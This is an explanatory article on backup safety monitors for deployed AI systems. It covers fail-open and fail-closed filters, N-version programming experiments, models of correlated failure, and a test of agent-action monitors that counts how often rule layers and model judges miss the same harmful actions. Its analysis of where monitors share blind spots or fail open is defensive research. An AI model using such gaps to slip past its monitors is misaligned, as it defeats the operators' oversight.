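# Independent Backup Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems

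## What is a backup monitor, and what is it supposed to catch?

A backup monitor is a person or a second system that checks the work of a deployed AI system, called the primary system, and can block, replace or escalate what it does. The primary system may be a chatbot that answers customers, a model that writes and runs code, or a program that reads road signs for a car.

Operators add a monitor because primary systems make mistakes and more training does not remove all of them. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) reports significant error rates in components built by machine learning (fitting a program to examples instead of writing out its rules). Some errors come from incomplete sensing, since a camera cannot see around a corner. The rest occur because the learning methods make more mistakes on uncommon cases than on common ones. *Fail-Controlled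 Classifiers* (Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues, 2025) advises engineers to treat a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) as an unreliable part, and to surround it with other parts that reject its output when they suspect a mistake. The larger system then has to handle a rejection, which engineers can plan for, instead of an unnoticed wrong answer.

The monitor can be wrong too. The National Academies give the example of a detector that checks whether a self-driving system is still in the conditions it was designed for, such as a motorway in daylight. A detector built with machine learning will also make errors. The value of a backup therefore depends on which errors it makes, and in particular on whether it misses the cases that the rest of the system has already got wrong.

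### One request, from question to answer

In an invented example, a pharmacy chain runs a chat assistant on its website. Company policy forbids the assistant from stating medicine doses for children under two, because a pharmacist has to do that. A father writes that his eight-month-old daughter has a fever and asks how much paracetamol he can give her.

The father's message first goes through an input check, which looks for threats, abuse and signs of self-harm, finds none and passes the message on. The primary system, a large language model, drafts a friendly reply that includes a dose in millilitres. Before the father sees the reply, an output check compares it with the policy, flags a dose for an infant and withholds the draft. This triggers the fallback, the response the operator has arranged for blocked messages, which could be a refusal, a less capable model or a person. Here it is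 a fixed message with the phone number of the pharmacist on duty. If the assistant could also place orders, an action check would review each order before it was placed.

The input check saw only the question, which was innocent. The output check could examine the model's answer, but only after the operator had paid for it and the father had waited for it. To shorten the wait, an operator can run the input check at the same time as the model and hold the answer back until the check finishes, as LiteLLM's *Bedrock Guardrails* documents. Showing the answer piece by piece shortens the wait further, but a user may read the beginning before the output check finds a problem. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes this mode as sending text in segments until a classifier detects something in a forbidden category.

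### What the monitor can be

The simplest monitor is a rule layer, a filter made of fixed written patterns with no trained model. The pharmacy might block every reply that contains a number followed by "ml". Such a rule takes almost no compute to run, and anyone can read it to see why it blocked a reply. But it would also block a sentence about 200 ml bottles of cough syrup and miss a dose written as "half a teaspoon".

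A safety classifier is a trained model that labels a request, output or action as allowed or not allowed under a policy. It learns from labelled examples, so it may well catch a disallowed request if the examples covered similar wording. Most classifiers produce a score, and the operator sets the threshold for acting on it. Khokhar and colleagues illustrate the effect of this threshold with three checks on one classifier, which reject predictions with confidence below 0.99, 0.9 and 0.7 respectively. A prediction with confidence 0.91 fails the strictest check and passes the other two.

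A model judge is a general language model prompted to give a verdict on another system's output or action. The operator can write its policy in ordinary sentences and revise it in an afternoon, but this requires running a second large model on every case. A human reviewer can do things that none of these programs can, such as ring the father back, but people read slowly and get through only a small part of the traffic.

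A monitor does not need to understand the output. Khokhar and colleagues include a watchdog timer among their designs, which measures how long the classifier takes and rejects results that arrive unusually early or late. The timer catches few kinds of fault, but it works with any classifier and adds hardly any delay.

A backup monitor can act before harm occurs or review it afterwards. The computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder discussed the second approach as "compromise recording" in their 1975 principles for protecting stored information. They compared it to an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet. A thief can get in easily, but the next person to open the cabinet will see the damage. They added that computer systems rarely relied on this approach because a clever intruder can undo the traces. Later review suits harms that someone can still reverse, such as a mistaken order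 that has not left the warehouse, but it is a poor defence against a wrong dose that a parent has already given. Operators can still choose to flag content without blocking it. In 2024, Microsoft's *Content filtering* described an "annotate only" setting of this kind for customers with special approval.

### When the monitor fires, and when it is down

A monitor that raises an alarm usually blocks the whole output, but it can also mask the offending part and let the rest through, as AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* explains. Whether a block makes anyone safer depends on the fallback. The pharmacy's fallback works only as long as someone answers the phone. Khokhar and colleagues point out that a car can brake when its reading of the road can't be trusted, and that a train can go into a safe state and stop. An aircraft in flight cannot simply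 stop its equipment, so its designers need a fallback that keeps it flying.

Monitors also break, time out and lose their network connection, so the operator has to decide in advance what happens to outputs the monitor could not check. A system that withholds them fails closed, and one that lets them through fails open. Microsoft's filter fails open. When it is down or too slow, the request completes unfiltered, and the response carries an error message that the customer's software has to look for. A comparable filter from MuleSoft rejects the request by default, while the defaults in Cisco's *Fail modes* are to fail open.

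There is a reasonable case for failing open. Otherwise, a ten-minute fault in a filter would take the whole assistant offline, and most of the users it turned away would have had harmless questions. Where people depend on the answers, an outage also does harm. MITRE's *CWE-636*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, nevertheless lists failing open as a design flaw. It attributes the flaw to a wish to "fail functional" to keep support costs down, and warns that failing open gives administrators, at the least, a false sense of security.

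Saltzer and Schroeder explain why that false sense of security can last. When a protection mechanism wrongly refuses access, people complain and someone soon finds the fault, but when it wrongly allows access, normal use may never reveal the mistake. They therefore advised designers to refuse by default and list the conditions for permission. Most safety classifiers instead list what is forbidden and allow everything else, so their mistakes tend to be the kind that go unnoticed.

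### A copy, a replacement and a checker

Engineers use the word "redundancy" for several arrangements, and a backup monitor is only one of them.

An identical copy is a second machine that runs the same model. It keeps the service going when a server fails. Comparing two copies can reveal that one has malfunctioned, but not which one. A third copy makes it possible to identify the faulty one by majority vote. Identical copies don't help with a flaw in the model itself, because every copy has the same flaw. If the pharmacy had run its assistant on five servers, the father would have got much the same answer from each.

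A differently built replacement does the primary system's job in a different way, for instance by using a model from another developer. Khokhar and colleagues describe a version called recovery blocks, in which several classifiers run in sequence until one makes a confident prediction. Replacements are attractive because customers keep getting answers. But something still has to decide when to switch, and the replacement may be confidently wrong.

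A checker examines the primary system's output without doing the primary's job. The pharmacy's output check, for example, can detect whether a reply contains a dose for a small child, but it can't advise customers. Detecting a dose is easier than giving medical advice, and where checking is easier than doing the task, a small monitor that is cheap to run can check a large model. This advantage shrinks as the policy becomes more demanding. A monitor that had to determine whether the dose was *correct* would need much of the knowledge that the primary system needed to state it.

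In experiments with tabular and image data, Khokhar and colleagues found that checking inputs suited systems that can tolerate many rejections, while recovery blocks, which switch to a replacement when a check fails, did better where accuracy mattered most. Many deployed systems need both a checker to raise the alarm and a replacement to take over.

### Two ways of being wrong

A monitor's miss rate is the share of harmful cases it lets through. Its false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases it blocks or flags. The two rates have different denominators, and confusing them causes a lot of trouble.

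Khokhar and colleagues describe how to count the errors of a monitored classifier. Let ε be the share of all cases that the classifier gets wrong, and φₘ the share that are wrong and that the monitor rejects. The share of cases in which a wrong answer gets past the monitor is then ε − φₘ. Suppose a primary system is wrong in 5% of cases and the monitor rejects nine-tenths of those errors, so φₘ is 4.5%. Wrong answers still get through in 0.5% of all cases. If we count the errors as the harmful cases, the miss rate is 0.5 divided by 5, or 10%. The monitor will also have rejected some of the 95% of answers that were right. The miss rate doesn't count these, so a useless monitor that rejected every answer would have a miss rate of zero.

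Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. In the self-driving example, the National Academies say the detector's designers have to choose an operating point that catches essentially every departure from the intended conditions while keeping false alarms acceptable. With a single monitor, the only way to reduce one error without increasing the other is to build a better monitor, but adding a second monitor seems to offer another way.

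### What a second monitor adds on paper

Suppose a primary system has produced 1,000 harmful outputs, and two monitors read all of them. Each monitor misses 100, a miss rate of 10%. An output gets through only if both monitors miss it. The share of harmful outputs that every monitor misses is the joint miss rate. The usual calculation assumes that monitor B misses 10% of the 100 outputs that monitor A missed, which leaves 10 of the original 1,000, for a joint miss rate of 10% × 10% = 1%.

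Adding monitors quickly reduces the share of outputs that get through. Three monitors that each catch only nine cases in ten would let 1 output in 1,000 through, and six would let through 1 in a million.

False alarms are a reason not to let either monitor block on its own. Suppose each monitor has a false alarm rate of 1% and the system receives a million harmless requests. One monitor alone would stop 10,000 of them. If either of two monitors can block, the system stops 19,900, which is 10,000 for each monitor minus the 100 that both flag. If the system blocks only when both monitors agree, it stops just those 100, but a harmful output then escapes if even one monitor misses it, and the number that escape rises from 10 to 190.

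Blocking an output when at least two of three monitors object is a compromise between blocking when any monitor objects and blocking only when all three do. Under this rule, a harmful output escapes only if at least two monitors miss it. If each monitor independently misses 10% of harmful outputs, the chance of that is 3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 for exactly two misses plus 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 for three, or 2.8%. If each monitor independently objects to 1% of harmless outputs, the same calculation gives a false alarm rate of about 0.03%.

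| The system blocks when | Harmful outputs let through, of 1,000 | Harmless requests stopped, of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| a single monitor objects (no backup) | 100 | 10,000 |
| either of two objects | 10 | 19,900 |
| both of two object | 190 | 100 |
| any of three objects | 1 | 29,701 |
| two of three object | 28 | 298 |
| all three object | 271 | 1 |

Voting is appealing because the two-out-of-three rule catches more harmful outputs than the single monitor and raises fewer false alarms. The best rule for a given product depends on how much harm a miss does, how much trouble a false alarm causes, and how rare harmful outputs are. If the 1,000 harmful outputs are mixed in with the million harmless requests, the either-may-block rule raises 20,890 alarms, of which only 990 are real, fewer than one in twenty. Human reviewers would spend most of their time on false alarms. Under two out of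 three, 972 of 1,270 alarms are real, which makes the reviewers' work manageable, but 18 more harmful outputs escape than under the either-may-block rule.

### The step that needs a reason

All but the first row of the table rest on one assumption. Two monitors have statistical independence if knowing that one missed a case says nothing about whether the other missed it. Only then may anyone multiply their miss rates. In general the joint miss rate is

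A's miss rate × B's miss rate *on the cases that A missed*,

and the shortcut replaces the second factor with B's miss rate on harmful cases at large. Those can be very different numbers. If B stumbles on exactly the 100 outputs that got past A, then B misses all of them, 100 harmful outputs get out, and the second monitor has contributed nothing but its false alarms. If B misses 40 of the 100, the system lets through four times what the multiplication promised. With luck B's failures might lie entirely elsewhere, and then nothing gets out at all. In every one of these cases a test of each monitor on its own would show the same reassuring 10%.

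If all the monitors err on the same cases, every row of the table becomes 100 misses and 10,000 false alarms, whatever the voting rule. Khokhar and colleagues call the share of cases that all classifiers get wrong the "double fault", and equate it with a common-mode failure, in which several components fail on the same occasion for the same or a related reason. They consider it one of the most critical situations to avoid in critical systems. Misses and false alarms also need to be checked separately, because two monitors could err independently on harmless requests and still fail together on harmful ones.

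A shared outage can make two monitors fail together. Suppose they judge cases independently but run on the same cloud service, which is down for 1% of requests, and both fail open. Of 1,000 harmful outputs, 10 arrive during an outage and all 10 get through. Both monitors also miss about 10 of the other 990, so the outages roughly double the number of harmful outputs that get through, from about 10 to about 20.

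If two monitors share a server, an engineer can find it on a diagram and move one monitor elsewhere. Saltzer and Schroeder had this kind of separation in mind when they recommended mechanisms that need two keys, like a bank's safe-deposit box. They argued that once different programs, organisations or people are responsible for the keys, no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open the lock. Two monitors form a two-key system if either can block an output, because the output then needs a pass from both. But a diagram does not show what the monitors have learned or which cases will confuse them both. Even if different teams built them from different code, on different machines, the 10% that one misses may be largely the same 10% that the other misses. Multiplying the two miss rates to get a combined rate of 1% is justified only if the misses are independent.

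## Why do separately built systems fail on the same cases?

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off its path about 40 seconds into its flight sequence, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to the inertial reference system, a unit with its own computer that measured the rocket's movements and orientation. The rocket carried two of these units, one active and the other running in parallel as a standby. The main computer would switch to the standby as soon as it detected that the active unit had failed.

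The two units had identical hardware and ran identical software. Shortly before the rocket veered, the standby unit tried to convert a 64-bit number into a 16-bit format that was too small to hold it. The conversion caused an error, and the unit shut down its processor, as its specification required. One data cycle (72 milliseconds) later, the active unit hit the same error and shut down too, so the main computer had no working unit to switch to.

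Neither unit had broken, and the Board called them "two still healthy critical units of equipment". The designers had planned for random hardware failures, where a quick shutdown is sensible because a working spare can take over. They had also checked the software for this type of error and found seven variables that could cause it. They protected four and left three unprotected because they believed that the values were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. They were wrong about one of the three. The software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4, and the project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's requirements, so nobody tested the unit on the trajectory it would fly.

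Ariane's two units shared every design fault because they were identical copies. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, point out that a program that has failed on a particular input will fail on it every time until someone removes the fault, and so will any copy of the program. They mention a partial exception from a study of Tandem computers, which ran two loosely synchronised copies of the software. The second copy survived 82% of software failures, because many of those failures depended on a momentary state of one machine that did not recur on the other. This exception did not help Ariane, because both units were measuring the same flight.

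The obvious remedy is to have somebody else write the software for the second unit.

### N-version programming

Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed N-version programming in 1977. Several teams (N of them) write the same program from the same specification without talking to each other. A computer runs all the versions on every input, and a voter outputs the result most versions agree on. Chen and Avizienis conjectured that because the teams worked independently, two versions would be much less likely to contain the same fault.

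Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested in 1986 whether separately written programs fail independently. Engineers were already using such programs. Two of them controlled the slats and flaps of the Airbus A310, and Swedish State Railways ran a pair around Gothenburg that turned the signals red whenever the two disagreed. Some engineers also hoped to save money. If two versions were unlikely to share a fault, a tester could run both on a huge number of inputs and assume that matching answers were right. Each version could also be less reliable than a single program would have to be. One suggestion was to buy versions by mail order from hobbyists.

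All of this depended on how rarely the versions would fail together. Avizienis wrote of a "low probability" of similar errors, which is too vague to test. Statistical independence can be tested because it implies a definite number of joint failures, and an experimenter can count how many occur.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Knight and Leveson suspected that people tend to make the same mistakes on a hard problem even when they work alone. They asked 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California at Irvine, to write the same program in Pascal. The program was part of an imaginary anti-missile system. It read simulated radar reflections, checked fifteen conditions (for example, whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given size) and decided whether to launch an interceptor.

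The students all worked from the same specification, which another group had already debugged in an earlier experiment. They were told not to discuss the project, and they could ask questions only by email, so that nobody would pick up hints in conversation. Each finished program had to pass an acceptance test of 200 random cases. Each program got a different set, because a shared set would have filtered out the common faults that the experiment was looking for.

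Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs. Each program had to produce 241 results per input, which they compared with the output of a 28th program, the "gold" version, already tested on several million cases. A program failed on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 results differed from the gold version's. Comparing the 27 programs only with each other could have missed mistakes they shared. Two earlier experiments had this problem because they treated output as correct whenever two versions agreed.

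Of the 27 programs, 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of inputs, including six that never failed. The worst failed on just under 1%.

To test for independence, Knight and Leveson used each program's observed failure rate to calculate how often two or more programs would fail on the same input if their failures were independent. If the failure rates are p₁, p₂ and so on, the chance that no program fails on a given input is the product of all the terms (1 − pᵢ). A similar calculation gives the chance that exactly one fails. Subtracting both from 1 gives the chance that at least two fail, which for these programs is about 127 inputs in a million. The actual count was 1,255, about 100 standard deviations above the prediction. A difference of 2.33 standard deviations would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level. On two of the inputs, eight of the 27 programs failed.

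For someone choosing a single backup, how often pairs of programs fail together matters more than how often the whole group does. According to the published counts, an average pair failed together on about 13 inputs in a million, some 36 times the roughly 0.36 predicted by multiplying their failure rates. A second program was still well worth having. A typical program failed on about 700 inputs in a million, and another program picked at random got about 98% of those right, compared with the 99.95% expected if failures were independent.

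Pairs of programs also varied widely around the average. Version 8, written in Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, written in California, failed on all of them. Version 24 failed on 260 inputs, but never on the same input as any of the Virginia programs.

### Same mistake, different failures

One shared fault was in how programs decided whether three radar points lie on a straight line. One way to check is to measure the angle at one point between the directions to the other two. The points are in line if the angle is zero, because the other two lie in the same direction, or if it is 180 degrees, because that point is between them. More than one student forgot the second possibility. This caused 231 failures in one program and only 37 in another, but whenever the second program failed, the first did too.

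In another case, four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. This gives the same result in exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, and the rounding changed the answer in borderline cases. The fault caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program, but it made two of them fail on the same input only eight times. So finding the same mistake in two programs does not show how often they will fail together.

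Programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment also sometimes failed on the same inputs because of faults that looked unrelated and were in quite different parts of the code. Knight and Leveson eventually realised that certain inputs were difficult for several ways of doing the calculation. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) examines the faults in the 27 programs and develops a model of how this happens.

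About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson offered two possible reasons. Some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people make mistakes on the same parts. Or compilers and ordinary testing may remove most one-off slips and leave the misconceptions that many people share. If the second explanation is right, careful debugging improves each program but increases the proportion of its remaining faults that are shared with other programs.

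### The critics and the reply

Avizienis and three of his former students criticized the experiment for years. They mainly complained that Knight and Leveson had tested a casual classroom exercise instead of N-version programming done properly. Knight and Leveson answered them point by point in 1990 in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

Knight and Leveson had a strong reply to the criticism of the programs' quality. The 27 programs had an average failure rate of 0.0007, compared with 0.27 in one of the critics' own experiments, although Knight and Leveson conceded that the inputs in that experiment may have been unusually difficult. The critics also thought that 200 acceptance test cases were far too few. Knight and Leveson answered that the students had already tested their programs themselves, and cited a study of eight other programs in which extensive testing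 was unlikely to find the faults that caused joint failures. That is plausible, because test designers may overlook the same things as the programmers.

The critics pointed to a six-version experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), which found only one identical pair among 82 faults. But this result counted matching faults, which had predicted joint failures poorly in the 27 programs. Nobody had tested the UCLA programs for independence. Their specification was also 64 pages long, compared with six for the 27 programs, because it prescribed many of the algorithms. This left the programmers less room to differ.

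Another objection came from Mark Joseph, one of the former students, who argued that an N-version system gives a wrong result only if the versions make *similar* errors. If they all go wrong in different ways, the voter will detect the disagreement. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that can't produce an answer has failed too. Joseph's argument has some force for a railway, which can stop its trains by turning the signals red, but little for safety monitors. A monitor usually has only two answers, allow or block, so any two monitors that let the same harmful output through have given the same wrong answer, and there is no disagreement to detect.

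The use of students and the small size of the programs, about 1,000 lines at most, are more serious limitations. Knight and Leveson did not claim that the result would extend to other software, but they noted that one participant with more than ten years of professional experience shared failures with a student who had none. They also suggested that professionals' mistakes might be more alike than students' because professionals have learned the same habits, but neither side had data on that.

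The best support came from a second experiment, reported in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, in which a NASA group led by David Eckhardt used 20 programs from four universities. The programmers followed methods close to those the critics had recommended, and one of the critics took part in the experiment. According to Knight and Leveson, the group ran the programs on 921,000 inputs and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. Interest in N-version programming has recently revived because AI has made extra versions cheap to write, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) describes.

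### A shock that hits both

The experiments show that separately written programs fail together, but a designer also needs to estimate how much protection is lost as a result. The simplest approach is to imagine a shock that knocks out both components at once. Engineers call the share of failures caused by such shocks the beta factor. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, calls it the standard treatment of common-cause failure and defines it as the probability that, given that one channel has failed, a common cause takes out the others too.

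Let Q be the probability that a monitor misses a harmful output, and let b be the beta factor. Each monitor's misses then fall into two groups. A fraction b comes from shocks, and these hit both monitors on the same occasion, so they add bQ to the joint miss rate. The rest, (1 − b)Q, come from causes peculiar to each monitor, and for these it is fine to multiply. Adding the two gives

P(both miss) = ((1 − b)Q)² + bQ.

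Suppose two monitors each miss 1% of harmful outputs, and 5% of each monitor's misses have a shared cause that makes both fail. Both monitors then miss 0.05% of harmful outputs because of shared causes and about 0.009% (0.0095 × 0.0095) by coincidence. The total is about 0.059%, roughly six times the 0.01% expected if all misses were independent. Shared causes account for about 85% of the joint misses, even though they account for only 5% of each monitor's misses. Adding a third monitor that fails from the same causes would hardly help, because it would reduce only the coincidental misses.

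The formula reduces to Q², the figure for independent failures, when b is 0. When b is 1, it gives Q, so the second monitor adds nothing. This was roughly the case for software faults in Ariane's two units.

The beta factor works well for causes that an engineer can point to on a diagram, such as a power supply or the cloud outage in the earlier example. It does less to explain the 27 student programs, which failed together on particular inputs without any shock and worked correctly on the next ones. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, were sceptical of an earlier model that summarised the dependence between programs in one correlation number, because the chance of failing together is likely to vary from input to input. They built their own model around that variation.

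### Some cases are harder for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee start by imagining all the programmers who might do a given job. They define the difficulty of an input as the share of those programmers whose programs would fail on it. If nobody's program would fail, the difficulty is 0, and if half would, it is 0.5. The same definition applies to monitors, where the inputs are harmful outputs and a failure is a miss.

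Now take two monitors at random from everything that developers might have built, and show both of them a case of difficulty θ. The first misses it with probability θ. So does the second, and because the two developers had no contact with each other, the chance that both miss it is θ × θ. The joint miss rate over all cases is therefore the average of θ². By a standard identity, the average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance, where the variance measures how widely the values spread around their average:

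P(both miss) = (mean difficulty)² + variance of difficulty.

The first term is the product of the two miss rates. The second is the increase in shared misses that comes from some cases being harder than others. It is a variance, so it can't be negative, and it is zero only if every case is equally difficult, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications. So two monitors that share no code and whose developers never met will still, on average, miss more of the same cases than they would if their failures were independent.

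The pharmacy assistant from the previous section shows how this might happen. Most of its forbidden replies would state a dose, such as "give her 2.5 ml", and nearly any monitor would catch those. But a few might tell the father to give the baby half of what he gave her older brother last winter. That reply contains no number or unit, and it makes sense only alongside an earlier message. A rule layer would miss it, and a classifier and a model judge might well miss it too.

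Suppose the assistant produces 10,000 harmful replies. Nine thousand are ordinary, and each of two monitors misses 1% of them. The other thousand are hard, and each monitor misses half. Each monitor therefore misses 90 ordinary replies and 500 hard ones, or 5.9% of the total. Multiplying 5.9% by 5.9% gives 0.35%, or 35 replies that get past both.

But 500 of the 590 harmful replies that A missed are hard, a much higher share than usual. B misses 250 of those and about one of the 90 ordinary ones. So 251 replies, or 2.5%, get past both systems, which is seven times the number expected from multiplying their miss rates. B misses over 42% of the replies that A missed, compared with 5.9% of harmful replies in general.

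The formula gives the same answer. The mean difficulty is 0.059, and its square is 0.0035. Adding the variance of 0.0216 gives 0.0251.

Adding monitors of the same kind helps less than one would hope. If six of them read every reply and any one could block it, the hard replies would still get past all six about one time in 64, and about 16 of the 10,000 would escape. Multiplying the monitors' average miss rates would predict only one escape in about 24 million. Majority voting can do even worse. Eckhardt and Lee show that if more than half of the possible versions fail on some input, adding voters makes a wrong majority on that input more likely.

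Separately built programs can fail together far more often than independence predicts, even when no input is extremely hard. In an example that Eckhardt and Lee considered realistic, 98.98% of inputs cause no program to fail, and even the worst inputs cause only one program in ten to fail. The average failure rate is 0.02%. By their formula, a pair of such programs would still fail together about 145 times as often as independence predicts. They calculated that a designer would need 17 versions to bring the failure rate of a voting system below one in a billion, compared with five if failures were independent. The departure from independence depends on how unevenly the failures are spread over the inputs, so a low failure rate is not evidence of independence.

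### Cases that are hard for only one of them

Eckhardt and Lee's model assumes that all developers find the same cases hard, which is natural if they come from the same pool and work in the same way. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extends the model to teams that deliberately use different methods, so the difficulty of each case depends on the method. For example, a reply might be hard for a filter that searches for numbers and units but easy for a model that reads the whole conversation.

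The derivation barely changes. For a given case, the chance that both monitors miss it is the difficulty for A times the difficulty for B. Averaging that product over all cases gives

P(both miss) = (mean difficulty for A) × (mean difficulty for B) + covariance of the two difficulties.

The covariance measures whether the two difficulties rise and fall together. If the cases that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B, it is positive, and the two systems fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. If each case is exactly as hard for A as it is for B, the covariance equals Eckhardt and Lee's variance. Unlike a variance, it can also be negative, which happens when A's hard cases tend to be easy for B. Joint failures are then rarer than under independence.

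In the example of the 10,000 harmful replies, suppose a thousand are still hard for each monitor, but a different thousand. A still misses 500 of its hard replies and 90 of the other 9,000, a miss rate of 5.9%. But the 500 are now ordinary replies for B, which misses only five of them. Of the 90 others that A misses, about ten are hard for B, and B misses half of those. It also misses about one of the remaining 80. In total, about 11 replies get past both monitors, or 0.11%, compared with 35 if the monitors' misses were independent.

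The monitors' hard cases may also overlap in part. The table gives the results for several amounts of overlap, with each monitor's miss rate held at 5.9%.

| Share of A's hard replies that are also hard for B | Replies that get past both, of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| all | 251 |
| half | 131 |
| one in ten | 35 |
| none | 11 |

In this example, an overlap of one in ten is equivalent to independence, because a tenth of all replies are hard for B, so knowing that a reply is hard for A reveals nothing about whether it is hard for B. Keeping two development teams apart is not enough to achieve independence. But if the two monitors find different things difficult, the overlap can be even lower, and they will fail on the same reply less often than independent monitors would.

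There is some evidence that this happens in practice. *Modeling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) applies the same approach to methods of finding software faults. These methods resemble a backup monitor more than N-version programs do, because they look for errors in somebody else's work. Zavala and Huhns (2008) report that experiments on different fault-finding procedures have produced better results than independence would predict.

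Still, a difference in how two systems are built helps only if it leads to a difference in where they fail. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini separate three kinds of diversity for this reason: in the way people work, in the programs they produce, and in the failures of those programs. Two teams may use different programming languages and both forget that an angle can be 180 degrees. Keeping teams apart also has a cost. Boeing decided against separately written software for its 777 because it would have had to restrict communication between its software and system engineers, and that communication is an important way of catching mistakes in the requirements. Every version built from a mistaken requirement will contain the mistake. Airbus did use diverse software on the A320 and its successors. Littlewood and his co-authors knew of no catastrophic accident that anyone had attributed to software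 design faults in a system of this type, but they considered the published data too thin to show how much of the credit belongs to diversity. (The choice of differences that are worth paying for comes up again under engineering remedies.)

Both models also describe only what to expect on average from a randomly chosen pair of versions, while an operator has one specific pair, as Popov and Strigini (1998) point out in *Conceptual Models for the Reliability of Diverse Systems*. That pair may be like versions 8 and 20 in the student experiment, where version 20 failed every time version 8 did, or like version 24 and any of the Virginia programs, which never failed together. Knowing that two monitors came from separate teams does not tell an operator which kind of pair they have. It is also not safe to assume independence until someone disproves it. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of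 Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no feasible experiment could justify the assumption at the extremely low failure rates that aircraft need, and that the arguments for it are too weak to adopt it as an axiom. Most AI monitors miss far more often than that, so their joint misses are at least common enough to count.

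## How can one tell whether two monitors miss the same cases?

One can tell by running both monitors on the same set of cases, which people have already labelled as harmful, and counting how many get past both. Each case falls into one of four groups: both monitors catch it, only A misses it, only B misses it, or both miss it. The counts form a two-by-two table, which separate tests of each monitor can't supply.

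Doctors face the same problem when they combine two tests for a disease. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a stool test for bowel cancer that patients took twice. The first test detected nine of the ten cancers. If the second had the same miss rate and its misses were independent of the first's, the pair would detect 99% of cancers. But the second test also missed the one cancer that the first had missed, so the pair detected only 90%. Ten cancers are too few for a precise estimate (the 95% confidence interval runs from about 60% to 98%), but without counting the cancers that both tests missed, the doctors would have had only the 99% estimate, which assumes independence.

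### A test with 560 harmful actions

Yang ran this kind of test on monitors for AI agents, models that act on a computer by running commands or changing files. The test set contained 1,119 proposed actions, each labelled allow, warn or block. The 560 labelled block are the harmful cases, the ones a monitor can miss.

Five monitors judged every action. One was a rule layer with 174 text patterns, and the other four were model judges: OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku, Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus. A monitor could answer allow, warn, block or review, where "review" meant passing the action to a person. Yang's lenient count of misses treats a review verdict as a catch, while the strict count treats it as a miss because the monitor has not stopped the action.

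The actions came with descriptions written by people, and 126 of the 560 harmful actions had a description containing a giveaway word. Yang therefore hid the descriptions from the judges. On one set of 87 harmful actions, an extra judge from the Chinese developer DeepSeek missed seven without the descriptions and none with them, by the strict count.

Wrong labels can also distort the result. If somebody labels a harmless action as harmful, two monitors that rightly allow it will appear to have missed the same case. For one part of the test set, an independent annotator relabelled all 224 candidate actions without seeing the original labels, and the project discarded the 31 where the two labels differed. This makes the remaining labels more reliable, but Yang notes that it also leaves the set with a higher proportion of clear-cut cases.

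### Two pairs, worked by hand

By the lenient count, the rule layer missed 75 of the 560 harmful actions (13.4%) and Opus missed 59 (10.5%). Both missed the same seven actions, and the rest of the table follows by subtraction.

| | Opus misses | Opus catches | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule layer misses | 7 | 68 | 75 |
| Rule layer catches | 52 | 433 | 485 |
| Total | 59 | 501 | 560 |

If the misses were independent, Opus would also miss 10.5% of the rule layer's 75 misses, or 7.9 actions (75 × 59 ÷ 560). The actual count was close, at seven.

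Haiku missed 59 actions too, but 29 of them were actions that Opus also missed.

| | Opus misses | Opus catches | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku misses | 29 | 30 | 59 |
| Haiku catches | 30 | 471 | 501 |
| Total | 59 | 501 | 560 |

If Opus and Haiku missed actions independently, we would expect both to miss the same action about 6.2 times (59 × 59 ÷ 560). The actual number is nearly five times as high. Opus missed almost half of the actions that Haiku missed, but only 6% of those that Haiku caught.

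An operator who already had Opus and chose a second monitor by its miss rate would pick Haiku over the rule layer. But Opus and Haiku together let 29 harmful actions through, compared with seven for Opus and the rule layer.

### Phi and its ceiling

To compare pairs of monitors with different miss rates, we need a common scale. The usual one is phi (φ), the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to yes-or-no data.

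Give a monitor a score of 1 for each case it misses and 0 for each case it catches. Its average score is then its miss rate, p. If we multiply the two monitors' scores on a case, the result is 1 only when both miss it, so the average of these products is the joint miss rate, P. The covariance of the scores is the average product minus the product of the averages, or P − p₁p₂. This is the amount by which the joint miss rate exceeds the prediction from independence. Dividing it by the two standard deviations, each of which is √(p(1 − p)), gives

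φ = (P − p₁p₂) / √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)).

Phi (φ) is zero if two monitors miss the same cases exactly as often as they would if their misses were independent, positive if they do so more often, and negative if less often. For Haiku and Opus, the joint miss rate is 0.0518 and the product of their individual miss rates is 0.0111. The difference, 0.0407, divided by 0.0943 gives a φ of 0.43. For the rule layer and Opus, φ is −0.02.

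The formula also works in reverse:

P = p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)).

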